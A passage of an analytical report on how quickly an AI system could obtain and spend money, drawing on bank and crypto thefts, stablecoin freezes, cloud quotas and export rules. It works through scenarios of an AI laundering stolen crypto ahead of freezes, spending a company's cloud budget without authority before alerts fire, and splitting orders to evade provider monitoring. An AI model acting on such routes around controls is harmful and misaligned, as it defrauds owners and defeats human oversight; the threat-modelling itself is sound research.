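Preparing the thefts took far longer than moving the money. In Brazil, preparation took more than 400 times as long, even counting only from the end of March. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, it took about 100 times as long as emptying the accounts at RCBC. Some of that time was unnecessary, since the accounts that sat unused for nine months could have been opened later. An AI could also learn, much faster than a person could, how a bank's payment software works. It would have more trouble speeding up the work of bribing an employee or opening accounts that nobody would question.

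An AI that already worked for a company like C&M could skip much of this. If the company had given it an employee's access, it wouldn't need to bribe anyone for a login. It would still need somewhere to send the money, and the thieves in both cases had arranged this weeks or months in advance.

Faster thinking would have helped the thieves less in 2016 than in 2025, because in 2016 they had to wait for an RCBC branch to open on Tuesday. Accuracy would have helped them more than speed that year. An AI would probably have included the correspondent banks' details the first time and spelled "Foundation" correctly. The spelling mistake helped Bangladesh recover $20 million, more than it has recovered from the Philippines in ten years.

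The Brazilian thieves sent one payment every 109 seconds on average, although a Pix payment takes only seconds. At one payment every ten seconds, all 166 would have left BMP in 28 minutes, long before the phone call at 4 a.m. However, the money would then have reached the crypto services all at once, and they had noticed unusual purchases even at the slower pace. A faster theft would have been harder for BMP to stop, but it might not have increased the amount the thieves could spend.

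Both cases are famous because so much money disappeared, so they can't show how often such thefts succeed. Some attempts fail. Vietnam's TPBank stopped an attempt to steal more than €1 million through fake Swift messages in late 2015. The two thefts show that a thief with the right access can move tens of millions of dollars in under an hour. Both groups of thieves also depended on people. Without the branch manager in Manila, the Bangladesh Bank thieves would have needed another place to send the money, and without the employee in São Paulo, the thieves in Brazil would have needed another way in.

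## Cryptocurrency: fast transfers, freezes and the way back to bank money

Cryptocurrency networks run at all hours and don't require payers to identify themselves. An AI agent with $5 million in crypto tokens could send all of it abroad on a Saturday night, without waiting for a bank to open or release a hold. The agent could still have trouble spending the money, because most companies that sell servers want dollars in a bank account, and some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them. Both problems slowed the thieves who robbed the crypto exchange Binance in October 2026, in the largest crypto theft on record.

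### When a crypto payment becomes final

Bitcoin has no central bank to declare a payment final. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, or batch of payments, to the shared ledger, and one of them succeeds about every ten minutes. If two versions of the ledger exist, the network follows the one that took more computing work, usually the longer one. Someone could therefore undo a payment by secretly building a longer version that leaves it out. Each block that honest miners add after the payment makes this harder.

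Suppose an attacker controls a share *q* of the network's computing power and is *z* blocks behind. The chance of ever catching up is

(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*))^*z*

With 10% of the computing power and six blocks to make up, the chance is about 1 in 530,000. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, made a more cautious estimate in 2008, which allowed for blocks the attacker might find while the recipient was still waiting. Nakamoto's method gives these chances of undoing a payment:

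| Blocks the recipient waits for | Average wait | Attacker with 10% of computing power | Attacker with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 20% | 63% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 1.3% | 32% |
| 6 | 1 hour | 0.02% | 13% |

Six blocks became the custom because they leave a small attacker a negligible chance of reversing a payment. The largest group of miners has had about 30% of Bitcoin's computing power, but its members are independent and could leave if the group attacked the network. Exchanges often accept a deposit after one to three blocks. Six blocks take an hour on average, but about one time in nine they take more than 90 minutes.

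Ethereum, the network whose currency is ether, reaches finality by voting. Its voters, called validators, each put up a deposit in ether. They vote in rounds of 32 slots, each lasting 12 seconds, and finality normally takes two rounds:

2 × 32 × 12 seconds = 12.8 minutes

A payment made early in a round may have to wait a few minutes longer. Each vote passes only if validators with at least two-thirds of the deposited ether support it. Two conflicting versions of the ledger could both pass only if validators with at least one-third of the deposited ether voted for both, and the network destroys the deposits of validators who do that. Validators have deposited roughly 36 million ether, so undoing a final payment would cost them about 12 million ether, worth about $21 billion at late November's prices.

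Other networks are faster because they produce blocks more quickly or need fewer computers to agree. On Tron, 27 elected block producers take turns adding a block every three seconds, and a payment is final after about a minute, once 19 of them have built on it. Solana payments have taken about 13 seconds to become final, and the network's developers have designed an upgrade to cut that to a fraction of a second.

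All these times are short compared with waiting out a weekend for a bank transfer. If a company sends $5 million in dollar tokens over Ethereum at 8 p.m. on a Friday, the payment is final by about 8:20. Fedwire doesn't reopen until 9 p.m. on Sunday.

### Who can freeze a stablecoin

The main stablecoins are blockchain programs that let their issuers block any address from sending or receiving the coins. A recipient whose address is blocked still has the coins but can't spend them, even if the payment was final. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody has that power over them.

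The main stablecoins of Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC) make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, according to *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026). The two companies long took different approaches to freezing suspicious tokens. Critics complained that Tether had no consistent policy, because it let some move freely and held others indefinitely. Until recently, Circle froze tokens only after a court order, by which time they might already have been moved.

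The GENIUS Act, a US law signed on July 18, 2025, requires issuers to be able to block or freeze illegal transactions and to obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy particular tokens. Foreign issuers must also be able to obey such orders before exchanges can offer their tokens in the United States. The act requires issuers to check their customers' identities and back their tokens with cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets. It takes effect by January 18, 2027, or earlier if regulators finish the main rules soon enough.

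An order from a court or government agency takes time to get, and a thief can move tokens in seconds. The law guarantees that an issuer can freeze tokens, but a freeze within the hour depends on whether the issuer is willing to act on a phone call or a message before an order arrives.

### Getting into and out of cryptocurrency

Most on-ramps and off-ramps are exchanges. In the United States and Europe, they have to check customers' identities much as banks do. When a customer sends tokens to another exchange, the two companies must also share the names of the sender and recipient. This rule covers transfers of $3,000 or more in the United States and of any amount in the European Union. Exchanges also use tracing software to check whether incoming tokens have passed through a wallet linked to a crime.

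| Step | Usual time | Reason for any wait |
|---|---|---|
| Open an exchange account | Minutes for a person, days or weeks for a company | Identity checks |
| Pay in dollars by ACH | Often available for trading at once, but the customer can't withdraw crypto for several days | The bank may return the payment |
| Pay in dollars by wire | Same business day | Fedwire's and the bank's hours |
| Withdraw crypto | Minutes, but often a day or more after a change of password | Protection against stolen logins |
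| Sell stablecoins for dollars | Seconds | None for ordinary amounts |
| Withdraw dollars | Minutes to three business days | Type of bank payment, limits and reviews |

A company that sells $5 million of USDC on an exchange at 6 p.m. on a Friday can complete the sale in seconds. If the exchange's bank doesn't send wires until 9 a.m. on Monday, the dollars leave 63 hours after the sale. An instant payment could arrive on Friday evening, but only if the exchange and both banks allowed one that large.

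Tether, which issues USDT, also redeems it for dollars, but only for verified customers and only in amounts of at least $100,000. It charges 0.1% or $1,000, whichever is more, so redeeming $5 million costs $5,000.

Stablecoin issuers also depend on banks. During the weekend in March 2023 when $3.3 billion of Circle's money was stuck at Silicon Valley Bank, holders of USDC couldn't turn it into dollars at the usual rate, and its price fell below 88 cents. They could still send USDC in minutes, but those who needed dollars that Saturday had to sell at a loss.

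Controls at exchanges often fail. More than a dozen former compliance workers at major exchanges, including Binance and OKX, told the Toronto Star and ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, that they could hardly keep up with criminals. Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to violating US anti-money-laundering laws. ICIJ found that in 2025 about $900 million flowed into Binance accounts from a platform that North Korean hackers were using to launder stolen funds. That total may include honest users' money, so it doesn't show how much came from the hackers.

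An AI agent could avoid off-ramps by spending crypto directly. It can already use crypto to rent servers, register domain names, buy data and hire some freelancers. A growing number of ordinary shops also accept stablecoins, but often through a payment company such as Stripe, which takes the tokens and pays the shop in dollars. The payment company makes the checks that an exchange would have made. Artemis, a crypto data company, estimated in early 2025 that businesses were paying one another about $36 billion a year in stablecoins. That amount has surely grown since, but it was less than 0.04% of the value ACH carried in 2025.

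### An hour in October

The theft from Binance was an unusually severe test of these controls. TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments, reports in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) that an attacker took $6.36 billion from Binance's wallets on ten blockchains on October 29. The attacker took most of it in about 20 minutes, according to a TRM statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). TRM and the FBI blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement.

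The attackers had been inside Binance for at least nine days, according to the exchange's November 3 report, which Chowdhary (2026) summarizes in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*. On October 20 they used an employee's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to compromise two engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. The investigation did not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

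TRM and another tracing company, Chainalysis, give times that seem to conflict. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) has money leaving from about 4:20 p.m. in New York and freezes starting by 5:14. TRM's times, which Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports in UTC, four hours ahead of New York, put the first freeze 13 minutes earlier. In New York time, the events fit together like this:

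| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:05 p.m. | The theft begins |
| About 4:24 p.m. | The main transfer of tokens on Ethereum |
| 4:38 p.m. | Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, suspects a theft and contacts Tether |
| 5:01 p.m. | Tether freezes 971 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 5:04 p.m. | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 5:15 p.m. | Binance says it is investigating a potential security issue |
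| 5:18 p.m. | Circle's chief executive announces its freeze |
| 5:25 p.m. | Tether's chief executive announces that it has frozen more than $1.5 billion |

The time of the main transfer comes from TRM's statement that Tether's first freeze came 37 minutes later. Chainalysis' start time of about 4:20 probably refers to this transfer, since its account concentrates on Ethereum and the smaller withdrawals had begun a quarter of an hour earlier. Chainalysis' phrase "by 5:14" is also consistent with a first freeze at 5:01. Chowdhary's report that both issuers began freezing less than 30 minutes after Monahan's message supports TRM's time.

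The first freeze came 56 minutes after the theft began. It took 33 minutes to notice the theft and another 23 to make the freeze. Bangladesh Bank, by contrast, took almost 90 hours to send RCBC its first request to stop the payments.

Smaller issuers were slower. Ripple, a crypto company, took an extra hour and froze 40.5 million of its dollar tokens at 6:01 p.m. By then the thieves had sold 48 million, more than half of those they had stolen. Another $296 million was in XRP, a currency that Ripple is closely linked to but can't freeze. Just after 8 p.m., an emergency committee that oversees Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved about $30 million out of the attacker's wallet. So on some blockchains, people can override a wallet's owner even when the token has no issuer.

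TRM counted $2.7 billion frozen that evening, or 42% of the total. Binance's report of November 3 gives $2.85 billion out of $6.34 billion, or 45%, and other estimates go up to about $3 billion. The totals vary because the companies counted at different times and valued the tokens differently.

### Paying 12% to escape a freeze

The thieves knew that a freeze was coming. According to Chainalysis, they put $500 million in stablecoins aside to exchange for currencies that no issuer could freeze. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million for ether worth $285 million. The loss was

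(325 − 285) ÷ 325 ≈ 12%

Accepting that loss made sense if they thought there was more than a 12% chance of losing the stablecoins to a freeze. It also shows what haste costs. In the market example of the 1% insight, the cost of a trade grew with the square root of its size. If $20 billion of ether changes hands in a day and its price typically moves by 4% (plausible but invented figures), an ordinary company buying $325 million of ether over a day would lose about

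4% × √(0.325 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.5%

The thieves paid more than 20 times that because they had minutes instead of a day and couldn't use the large exchanges that check customers.

They exchanged about $16 million a minute. At that pace, exchanging the $2.7 billion that TRM later counted as frozen would have taken another 2 hours and 46 minutes, and the price would probably have worsened as they used up the best offers. The issuers had time to freeze most of the stablecoins because buyers couldn't absorb such a large sum in an hour.

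An AI that began selling as soon as the main transfer arrived would have had 37 minutes before Tether's first freeze. At the thieves' pace of about $16 million a minute, it could have exchanged about $600 million instead of $325 million. The extra $275 million would buy the $5 million room of servers 55 times over, but it is only about a tenth of what the issuers froze. Selling faster would have meant accepting even worse prices.

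The price of ether then fell from the $2,650 or so that the thieves had paid to about $1,760 by November 20. If they still held all the ether they bought in those 20 minutes, their $325 million had shrunk to about $215 million in three weeks. Anyone who avoids stablecoins for fear of a freeze takes the risk of such a loss, including an AI saving for equipment priced in dollars.

### Four weeks of moving the money

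The thieves moved their remaining tokens quickly. By November 2, Elliptic, a third tracing company, had counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The money went to a new wallet every 25 seconds. These figures are consistent, since reaching 12,000 wallets at that rate takes about three and a half days.

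Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, thought that people were probably supervising the automated software and that no AI agent was running it. An investigator at Chainalysis said the software followed prepared steps, taking the next one whenever a wallet received money or a buyer became available. A fairly simple program can therefore already move crypto faster than investigators can follow by hand. A capable AI would be better at changing its plans when something went wrong, but it would still have to wait for buyers.

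By November 20, Elliptic had counted more than 27,000 wallets and 90,000 transactions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). That averages one new wallet every 1.75 minutes since November 2, about a quarter of the earlier pace. Elliptic had identified $149 million in bitcoin, 2.3% of what the thieves took, going through services that hide where coins came from. It saw few signs that anyone had turned the money into cash.

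| Where the money was around November 20 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion |
| In wallets linked to the theft, mostly as ether and bitcoin | $2.35 billion |
| The rest of Elliptic's estimate of the theft | About $1.2 billion |

The last row is the remainder of the $6.43 billion that Elliptic thinks the thieves took. It includes money that investigators had lost track of, fees, and probably losses from falling prices. All 18,270 bitcoin that the thieves had taken directly from Binance remained unmoved in the linked wallets. Between November 17 and 20, the thieves emptied five of their nine largest ether wallets, which held about $860 million. They sent most of that to new wallets without exchanging it and converted only about $70 million to bitcoin.

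In November the FBI seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. Most of this had probably been frozen already, because the total frozen or seized was $2.85 billion both on November 3 and in late November. The seizure can still be a step toward returning the money to Binance. Radar Digital reports that Binance hadn't said how much it had received back. Binance had replaced its customers' assets from its own funds by November 13.

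Binance also got a court in Abu Dhabi to order a worldwide freeze covering up to $6.5 billion and about 26,000 addresses. The order can't stop bitcoin from moving, but an exchange that accepts coins from one of those addresses may be violating it, so the coins become harder to sell.

AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that by the end of November, blockchain researchers thought the launderers were getting closer to cashing out part of the money. North Korea may already have been paid. Michael Barnhart, who has tracked its hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. If that happened here, the hackers got their cash at a discount but much sooner than it appears from the blockchain records, and the launderers had to wait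 to cash out.

### Bybit, where almost nothing was frozen

TraderTraitor had also stolen about $1.5 billion, almost all of it in ether, from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Daily Hodl (2025) reports Elliptic's finding that within two hours the thieves had divided the money among 50 wallets holding about 10,000 ether each. Less than two weeks after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said the thieves had converted most of it to bitcoin.

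| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.4 billion |
| What the thieves took | Almost all ether | Stablecoins, bitcoin, ether and other tokens |
| Share frozen | About 3% | 42% to 45% |

The type of token clearly mattered most, since Tether and Circle had no power over Bybit's ether. The response also mattered, though Novaknown attributes the difference to the type of token and not to a better response. If Circle had waited for a court order, as it used to, the thieves would have had time to exchange the $823 million in Circle's tokens, and the share frozen on the first evening would have been about 30% instead of 42%.

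The comparison also suggests that thieves might adapt by taking bitcoin and ether first if they could choose, but a thief who robs an exchange can only take from what its customers hold. An AI that earned its money could choose its currencies from the start, and would have much less reason to worry about a freeze anyway.

### Smaller thefts and honest money

Few thefts are nearly as large as these. Global Ledger (2026), another company that sells tracing software, studied 255 crypto thefts in 2025. In the fastest, the money first moved two seconds after the theft. In the second half of the year, 84.6% of thieves had moved money before anyone publicly reported the theft, according to *Crypto’s 2-Second Laundering Era*, a summary of the findings. Fully laundering the money took 10.6 days on average, longer than before, because exchanges and tracing companies watched for the stolen coins once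 the theft was public.

These 255 thefts took $4.04 billion in all. Excluding Bybit, they averaged about $10 million, so they are a better guide than Binance to what would happen to an AI that stole $5 million to buy a room of servers. BeInCrypto, a crypto news site, reports that companies and authorities froze only 9.5% of the money and that victims got back 6.5%. Nearly half was still unspent when Global Ledger did its analysis. Some thieves may have been waiting for investigators to lose interest, and others may not have found a safe way to spend the money.

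On this evidence, a thief who takes a few million dollars in crypto will usually keep control of it, but will often need more than a week to turn it into money that an ordinary seller accepts. Most of that time is spent waiting for buyers and avoiding exchanges that watch for stolen funds, though an AI could think in the meantime. The delay would hinder an AI only a little if it could wait ten days, but a lot if it had to finish before people reacted, because a theft like the one from Binance becomes world news within hours.

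Cryptocurrency transfers take between a few seconds and an hour at any time of the week, which supports the view that money would be no obstacle to an AI. Some coins also stay out of the authorities' reach, as the bitcoin taken from Binance did, but issuers froze most of the stablecoins. Institutions are more likely to limit how fast an AI could convert very large stolen sums, which was slow and expensive and took place while several tracing companies and the FBI were watching.

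Little of either side's evidence applies to an AI that gets its crypto legitimately. A company with a verified account can usually sell $5 million in stablecoins within seconds and have the dollars in its bank account on the next business day. If an AI ran that company's treasury, tracing software would find nothing wrong with the tokens, and Tether and Circle would have no reason to freeze them.

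## Turning money into large purchases

A buyer with money in a bank account still needs a seller to accept the order. A seller accepts an order for an hour of server time in seconds, but can take weeks to accept one for a room of servers. The times in this section run from the buyer's first contact with a seller to an accepted order, and exclude manufacture and delivery.

### $500 of online services

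Most online services accept a new customer's card within minutes, without anyone at the seller reviewing the order. Some also take cryptocurrency; Qu and colleagues mention OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' AI models.

Sellers limit their risk by capping what new customers can spend. Under OpenAI's published terms in 2025, a new business customer could buy at most $100 of access to its models a month. The cap rose to $500 once the customer had paid at least $50 and seven days had passed since the first payment. It rose to $200,000 after $1,000 in payments and 30 days, and an AI with more money could not have shortened that wait. For some advanced models, OpenAI also required a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organization every 90 days.

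### $50,000 of cloud computing

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, limits how many servers each account can run at once. AWS's European documentation, *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, gives a default quota of zero for servers with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A new customer can start a small ordinary server immediately but has to ask AWS for access to even one GPU.

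AWS counts quotas in virtual processors. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs counts as 192, so a customer with a quota of 0 must request an increase to 192, separately for each region. AWS usually approves small increases automatically and sends larger ones to support staff, according to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*. In *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, a guide for start-ups on AWS's website, Jamison (2026) puts the usual wait at 15 minutes to 48 hours. Jamison attributes refusals to customers having used AWS too little or asked for too big an increase.

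Customers who pay in advance may also need AWS's permission to buy GPU time. AWS sells this time in reserved blocks, and *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a server with 72 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs at about $762 an hour, charged up front. At that price, $50,000 buys about 66 hours. But AWS Fundamentals, a site that lists AWS's quotas, shows a default quota of zero for some kinds of block.

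### $5 million of equipment

A company buying $5 million of servers normally negotiates with a manufacturer or reseller. The seller prepares a quote, checks the buyer's name against sanctions lists, asks where the machines are going, and either reviews the buyer's credit or asks for payment in advance. Then both sides sign a contract. Sellers often want a deposit on machines they build to order. With a 30% deposit, the buyer would pay $1.5 million at signing and the rest before shipment. If the two sides don't trust each other, an escrow company can hold the money until the goods arrive, but it will want to identify both of them first.

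A wire can carry $5 million in minutes, so nearly all the time in a large purchase goes to people making decisions. A 2024 survey by 6sense, which sells software to sales teams, found that business purchases took about 11 months on average, and that buyers first contacted a seller about 70% of the way through. They spent roughly the first eight months comparing products and getting colleagues to agree, which an AI in charge of its own company could do in an afternoon.

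The other three months or so also involve the seller. That figure covers many kinds of purchases, most of them far from urgent. A buyer that knew exactly what it wanted and offered to pay in full could probably finish in a few weeks.

### $500 million of capacity

Half a billion dollars is more than a customer can spend through AWS's ordinary booking system. AWS allows up to 256 servers across all of a customer's reserved blocks, and AWS (2026) offers blocks of up to six months. If each server has eight GPUs at the B200 price of $10.58 an hour, the most a customer could reserve is

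256 × 8 × $10.58 × 24 hours × 182 days ≈ $95 million

Anything larger needs a negotiated contract. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, reported in its 2025 prospectus that customers typically paid 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance. For a $500 million contract, that is $75 million to $125 million. CoreWeave borrows much of the money for its chips, and its lenders care whether the customer can pay the rest. An unknown buyer would probably have to pay far more up front or find a guarantor.

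The buyer's board usually has to approve a purchase this large. Boards of large US companies meet about eight times a year, so the average wait for the next scheduled meeting is about three weeks. A board can act sooner, because Delaware law, which governs many US companies, lets directors approve a deal in writing without meeting if they all agree.

The next table gives rough estimates of the whole process. No survey measures these times directly.

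| Purchase | New customer with the money | Established customer | Main cause of delay for the new customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 of online services | Minutes, or a week if a spending cap applies | Seconds to minutes | Caps on new accounts |
| $50,000 of cloud computing | Hours to a week | Minutes, within its quota | Quota review |
| $5 million of equipment | Two to eight weeks | A day to two weeks | Vetting and contract |
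| $500 million of capacity | Three months to a year | One to four months | Negotiation and the seller's financing |

### Ordering before paying

Established companies can make large purchases faster partly because they often don't have to pay right away. Under trade credit, a supplier accepts an order on the buyer's promise to pay later, typically in 30 to 60 days. The supplier sets a credit limit after looking at the buyer's accounts, credit reports and payment record. Some suppliers insure against unpaid bills, in which case the insurer also sets a limit for each buyer.

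A company with a $5 million limit and 30 days to pay can buy

$5 million × (365 ÷ 30) ≈ $61 million

of goods a year if it pays every bill on time. Payment speed hardly affects when it can place an order, because the supplier ships first.

A new company has no payment record, so suppliers usually start it with a small credit limit or require payment in advance. An AI running the company could pay every bill as soon as it arrived, but suppliers often report payments to credit agencies only once a month, so building a good record would still take months.

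Many cloud computing customers also buy on credit, because providers bill them at the end of the month. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn said a Nebraska man obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers from January to August 2021 and never paid for it. He had persuaded them to raise his limits and defer his bills, and he deflected their questions about his usage and debts. In 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

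This case is the best available evidence that a near-stranger can get millions of dollars' worth of computing without having the money. He obtained it over about eight months, at an average of roughly $15,000 a day. An AI could have written the same requests faster and to more providers at once, but the providers would also have questioned it sooner if its usage had grown faster.

### Why cash raises questions

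A seller who is paid in advance doesn't need to check the buyer's credit, because there is no bill left to collect. But the payment doesn't show where the money came from or what the buyer will do with the goods.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists "red flags" for exporters, including a customer who is willing to pay cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance, and a customer with little or no business background. A month-old company that offers $5 million up front for AI servers would match both, even if it earned the money honestly. An exporter who sees a red flag is supposed to find an explanation before going ahead with the sale.

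A US seller also commits a crime if it knowingly takes more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds, but many sellers assume that the buyer's bank has already checked a wire. A business that receives over $10,000 in cash must report it to the government within 15 days, but a wire doesn't count as cash under that rule. So a seller may ask few questions if the money comes from a well-known bank and the buyer has a plausible website, office and purpose.

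Sellers vet buyers less carefully because they want the sale. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If the reports are right, a seller may not know where its products end up even when the orders are worth billions.

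### Rules on renting and buying AI chips

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists as not enacted. It would not have covered American customers, so an AI could have avoided it by renting servers through a company in Ohio. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which providers would check a large customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. Providers can already ask about these things, but each decides how much to ask.

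Export rules now apply indirectly to some customers who rent computing. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). (BIS here is the Bureau of Industry and Security, not the Bank for International Settlements.) A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy.

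A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes part of that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across them.

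The unit multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, which puts the limit at roughly 330 B200 GPUs. At AWS's price, $5 million would rent about 656 B200s for a month, which is over the limit, or 108 for six months, which is under it. The rule therefore depends on how much computing a customer uses at once, not on how much the customer spends.

The rule also depends on nationality, so it wouldn't stop an AI that used a Texas company. But data centers abroad have to find out who owns their customers to know which ones the rule covers, so they will probably ask every large renter more questions. Johnson quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers and their direct and indirect owners.

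Congress may go further and let the government directly control remote use of chips. The House passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, and it was waiting for a Senate vote in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the export license requirement for physical chips depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered. The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. Federal regulations normally give officials 90 days to decide on a license application or refer it to the president. A $5 million order from a new Singaporean company could wait three months for the license alone,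 whereas the same order from an American company for delivery in Ohio would not need one.

### Three buyers of $5 million of computing

Suppose three buyers each want those 656 GPUs for a month, as soon as possible. One is a new US company with $5 million in the bank. Another holds $5 million in stablecoins. The third is an AI that already runs a large company's cloud account.

The new company can register with a cloud provider in minutes, but it has no usage history. Suppose the provider first limits it to one eight-GPU server, then doubles its quota with each request, taking two days each time. The company would need seven requests, or two weeks, to reach the 82 servers it wants. That rule is invented, and a sales representative might approve the whole order sooner after seeing a business plan and a deposit, or might refuse it.

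The crypto holder can immediately buy small amounts of computing from providers that take tokens, but few of them are likely to have 656 GPUs free. If the holder sells the tokens for dollars, it has to wait as the new company does and may have to explain where the tokens came from. Qu and colleagues note that a provider can also close an agent's account, however much money the agent has.

The AI with the existing account may not have to ask anyone. If the company's quota is large enough, the AI can start the servers at once and the bill comes later. If not, the company's long usage history supports a request for a larger quota.

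| Buyer | Documented waits | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| New company with bank money | 15 minutes to 48 hours for most quota requests, with refusal possible | One to four weeks |
| Crypto holder, paying in tokens | Seconds to an hour for payment | Minutes for a small order; days or weeks to assemble $5 million of computing, if enough is available |
| Crypto holder, selling for dollars | Usually one business day with a verified exchange account, then the same quota requests | One to five weeks |
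| AI with an existing account, within its quota | None | Minutes |
| AI with an existing account, above its quota | 15 minutes to 48 hours for most requests | Hours to a week |

The provider would have little reason to question the third buyer, as the middle view predicts. The account's owner might object if the AI had no authority to spend the money. The GPUs would cost about $167,000 a day, and AWS's billing data can lag by up to a day, so the AI could spend that much before an automatic cost alert went out. A hard limit on the account would work better than an alert because it would stop the servers from starting.

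The estimates for the two newcomers are much less certain than the one for the existing account, because they depend on how individual providers treat unusual customers, and providers don't publish that.

### Splitting the order

A newcomer could ask 100 providers for $50,000 of computing each. This is easier than splitting money across many bank accounts, because one genuine company can buy from 100 sellers without using a false name or a money mule. If 70% of providers accepted, 143 applications would be enough to spend the whole $5 million. An AI could send them all within minutes, then wait only as long as the slowest reply it needed.

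Today's providers would have trouble noticing a large purchase split among them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer refused by one provider can divide its computing among others. It describes a proposal for each provider to add up a customer's use and raise a warning as the total nears a threshold. Under that proposal, a provider that saw only its own $50,000 share would raise no warning. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that catching split orders would probably require providers to share information. It also suggests that providers report each customer's use twice a year, which could reveal a pattern but would come months too late to stop a purchase completed in a week.

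The buyer's own bank can see more, because all 100 payments leave the same account. Its fraud software might hold payments to so many new recipients.

GPUs split among 100 data centers can run separate copies of an AI, which is all that the replication scenarios require. They are much less useful for training one large model, because training needs very fast connections between the chips. Orders for physical servers are harder to split. If each server costs $400,000, $5 million buys about 12, so the buyer can place at most 12 orders, and every seller will ask for a delivery address.

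There aren't enough sellers to split a $500 million purchase of computing into small orders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted just over 200 companies renting out GPUs in late 2025. If all of them accepted the same customer, each would have to supply about $2.5 million of computing, which is far too much for a small provider to supply without a contract. The largest providers would have to take most of the order, and they are the most likely to have staff who vet customers.
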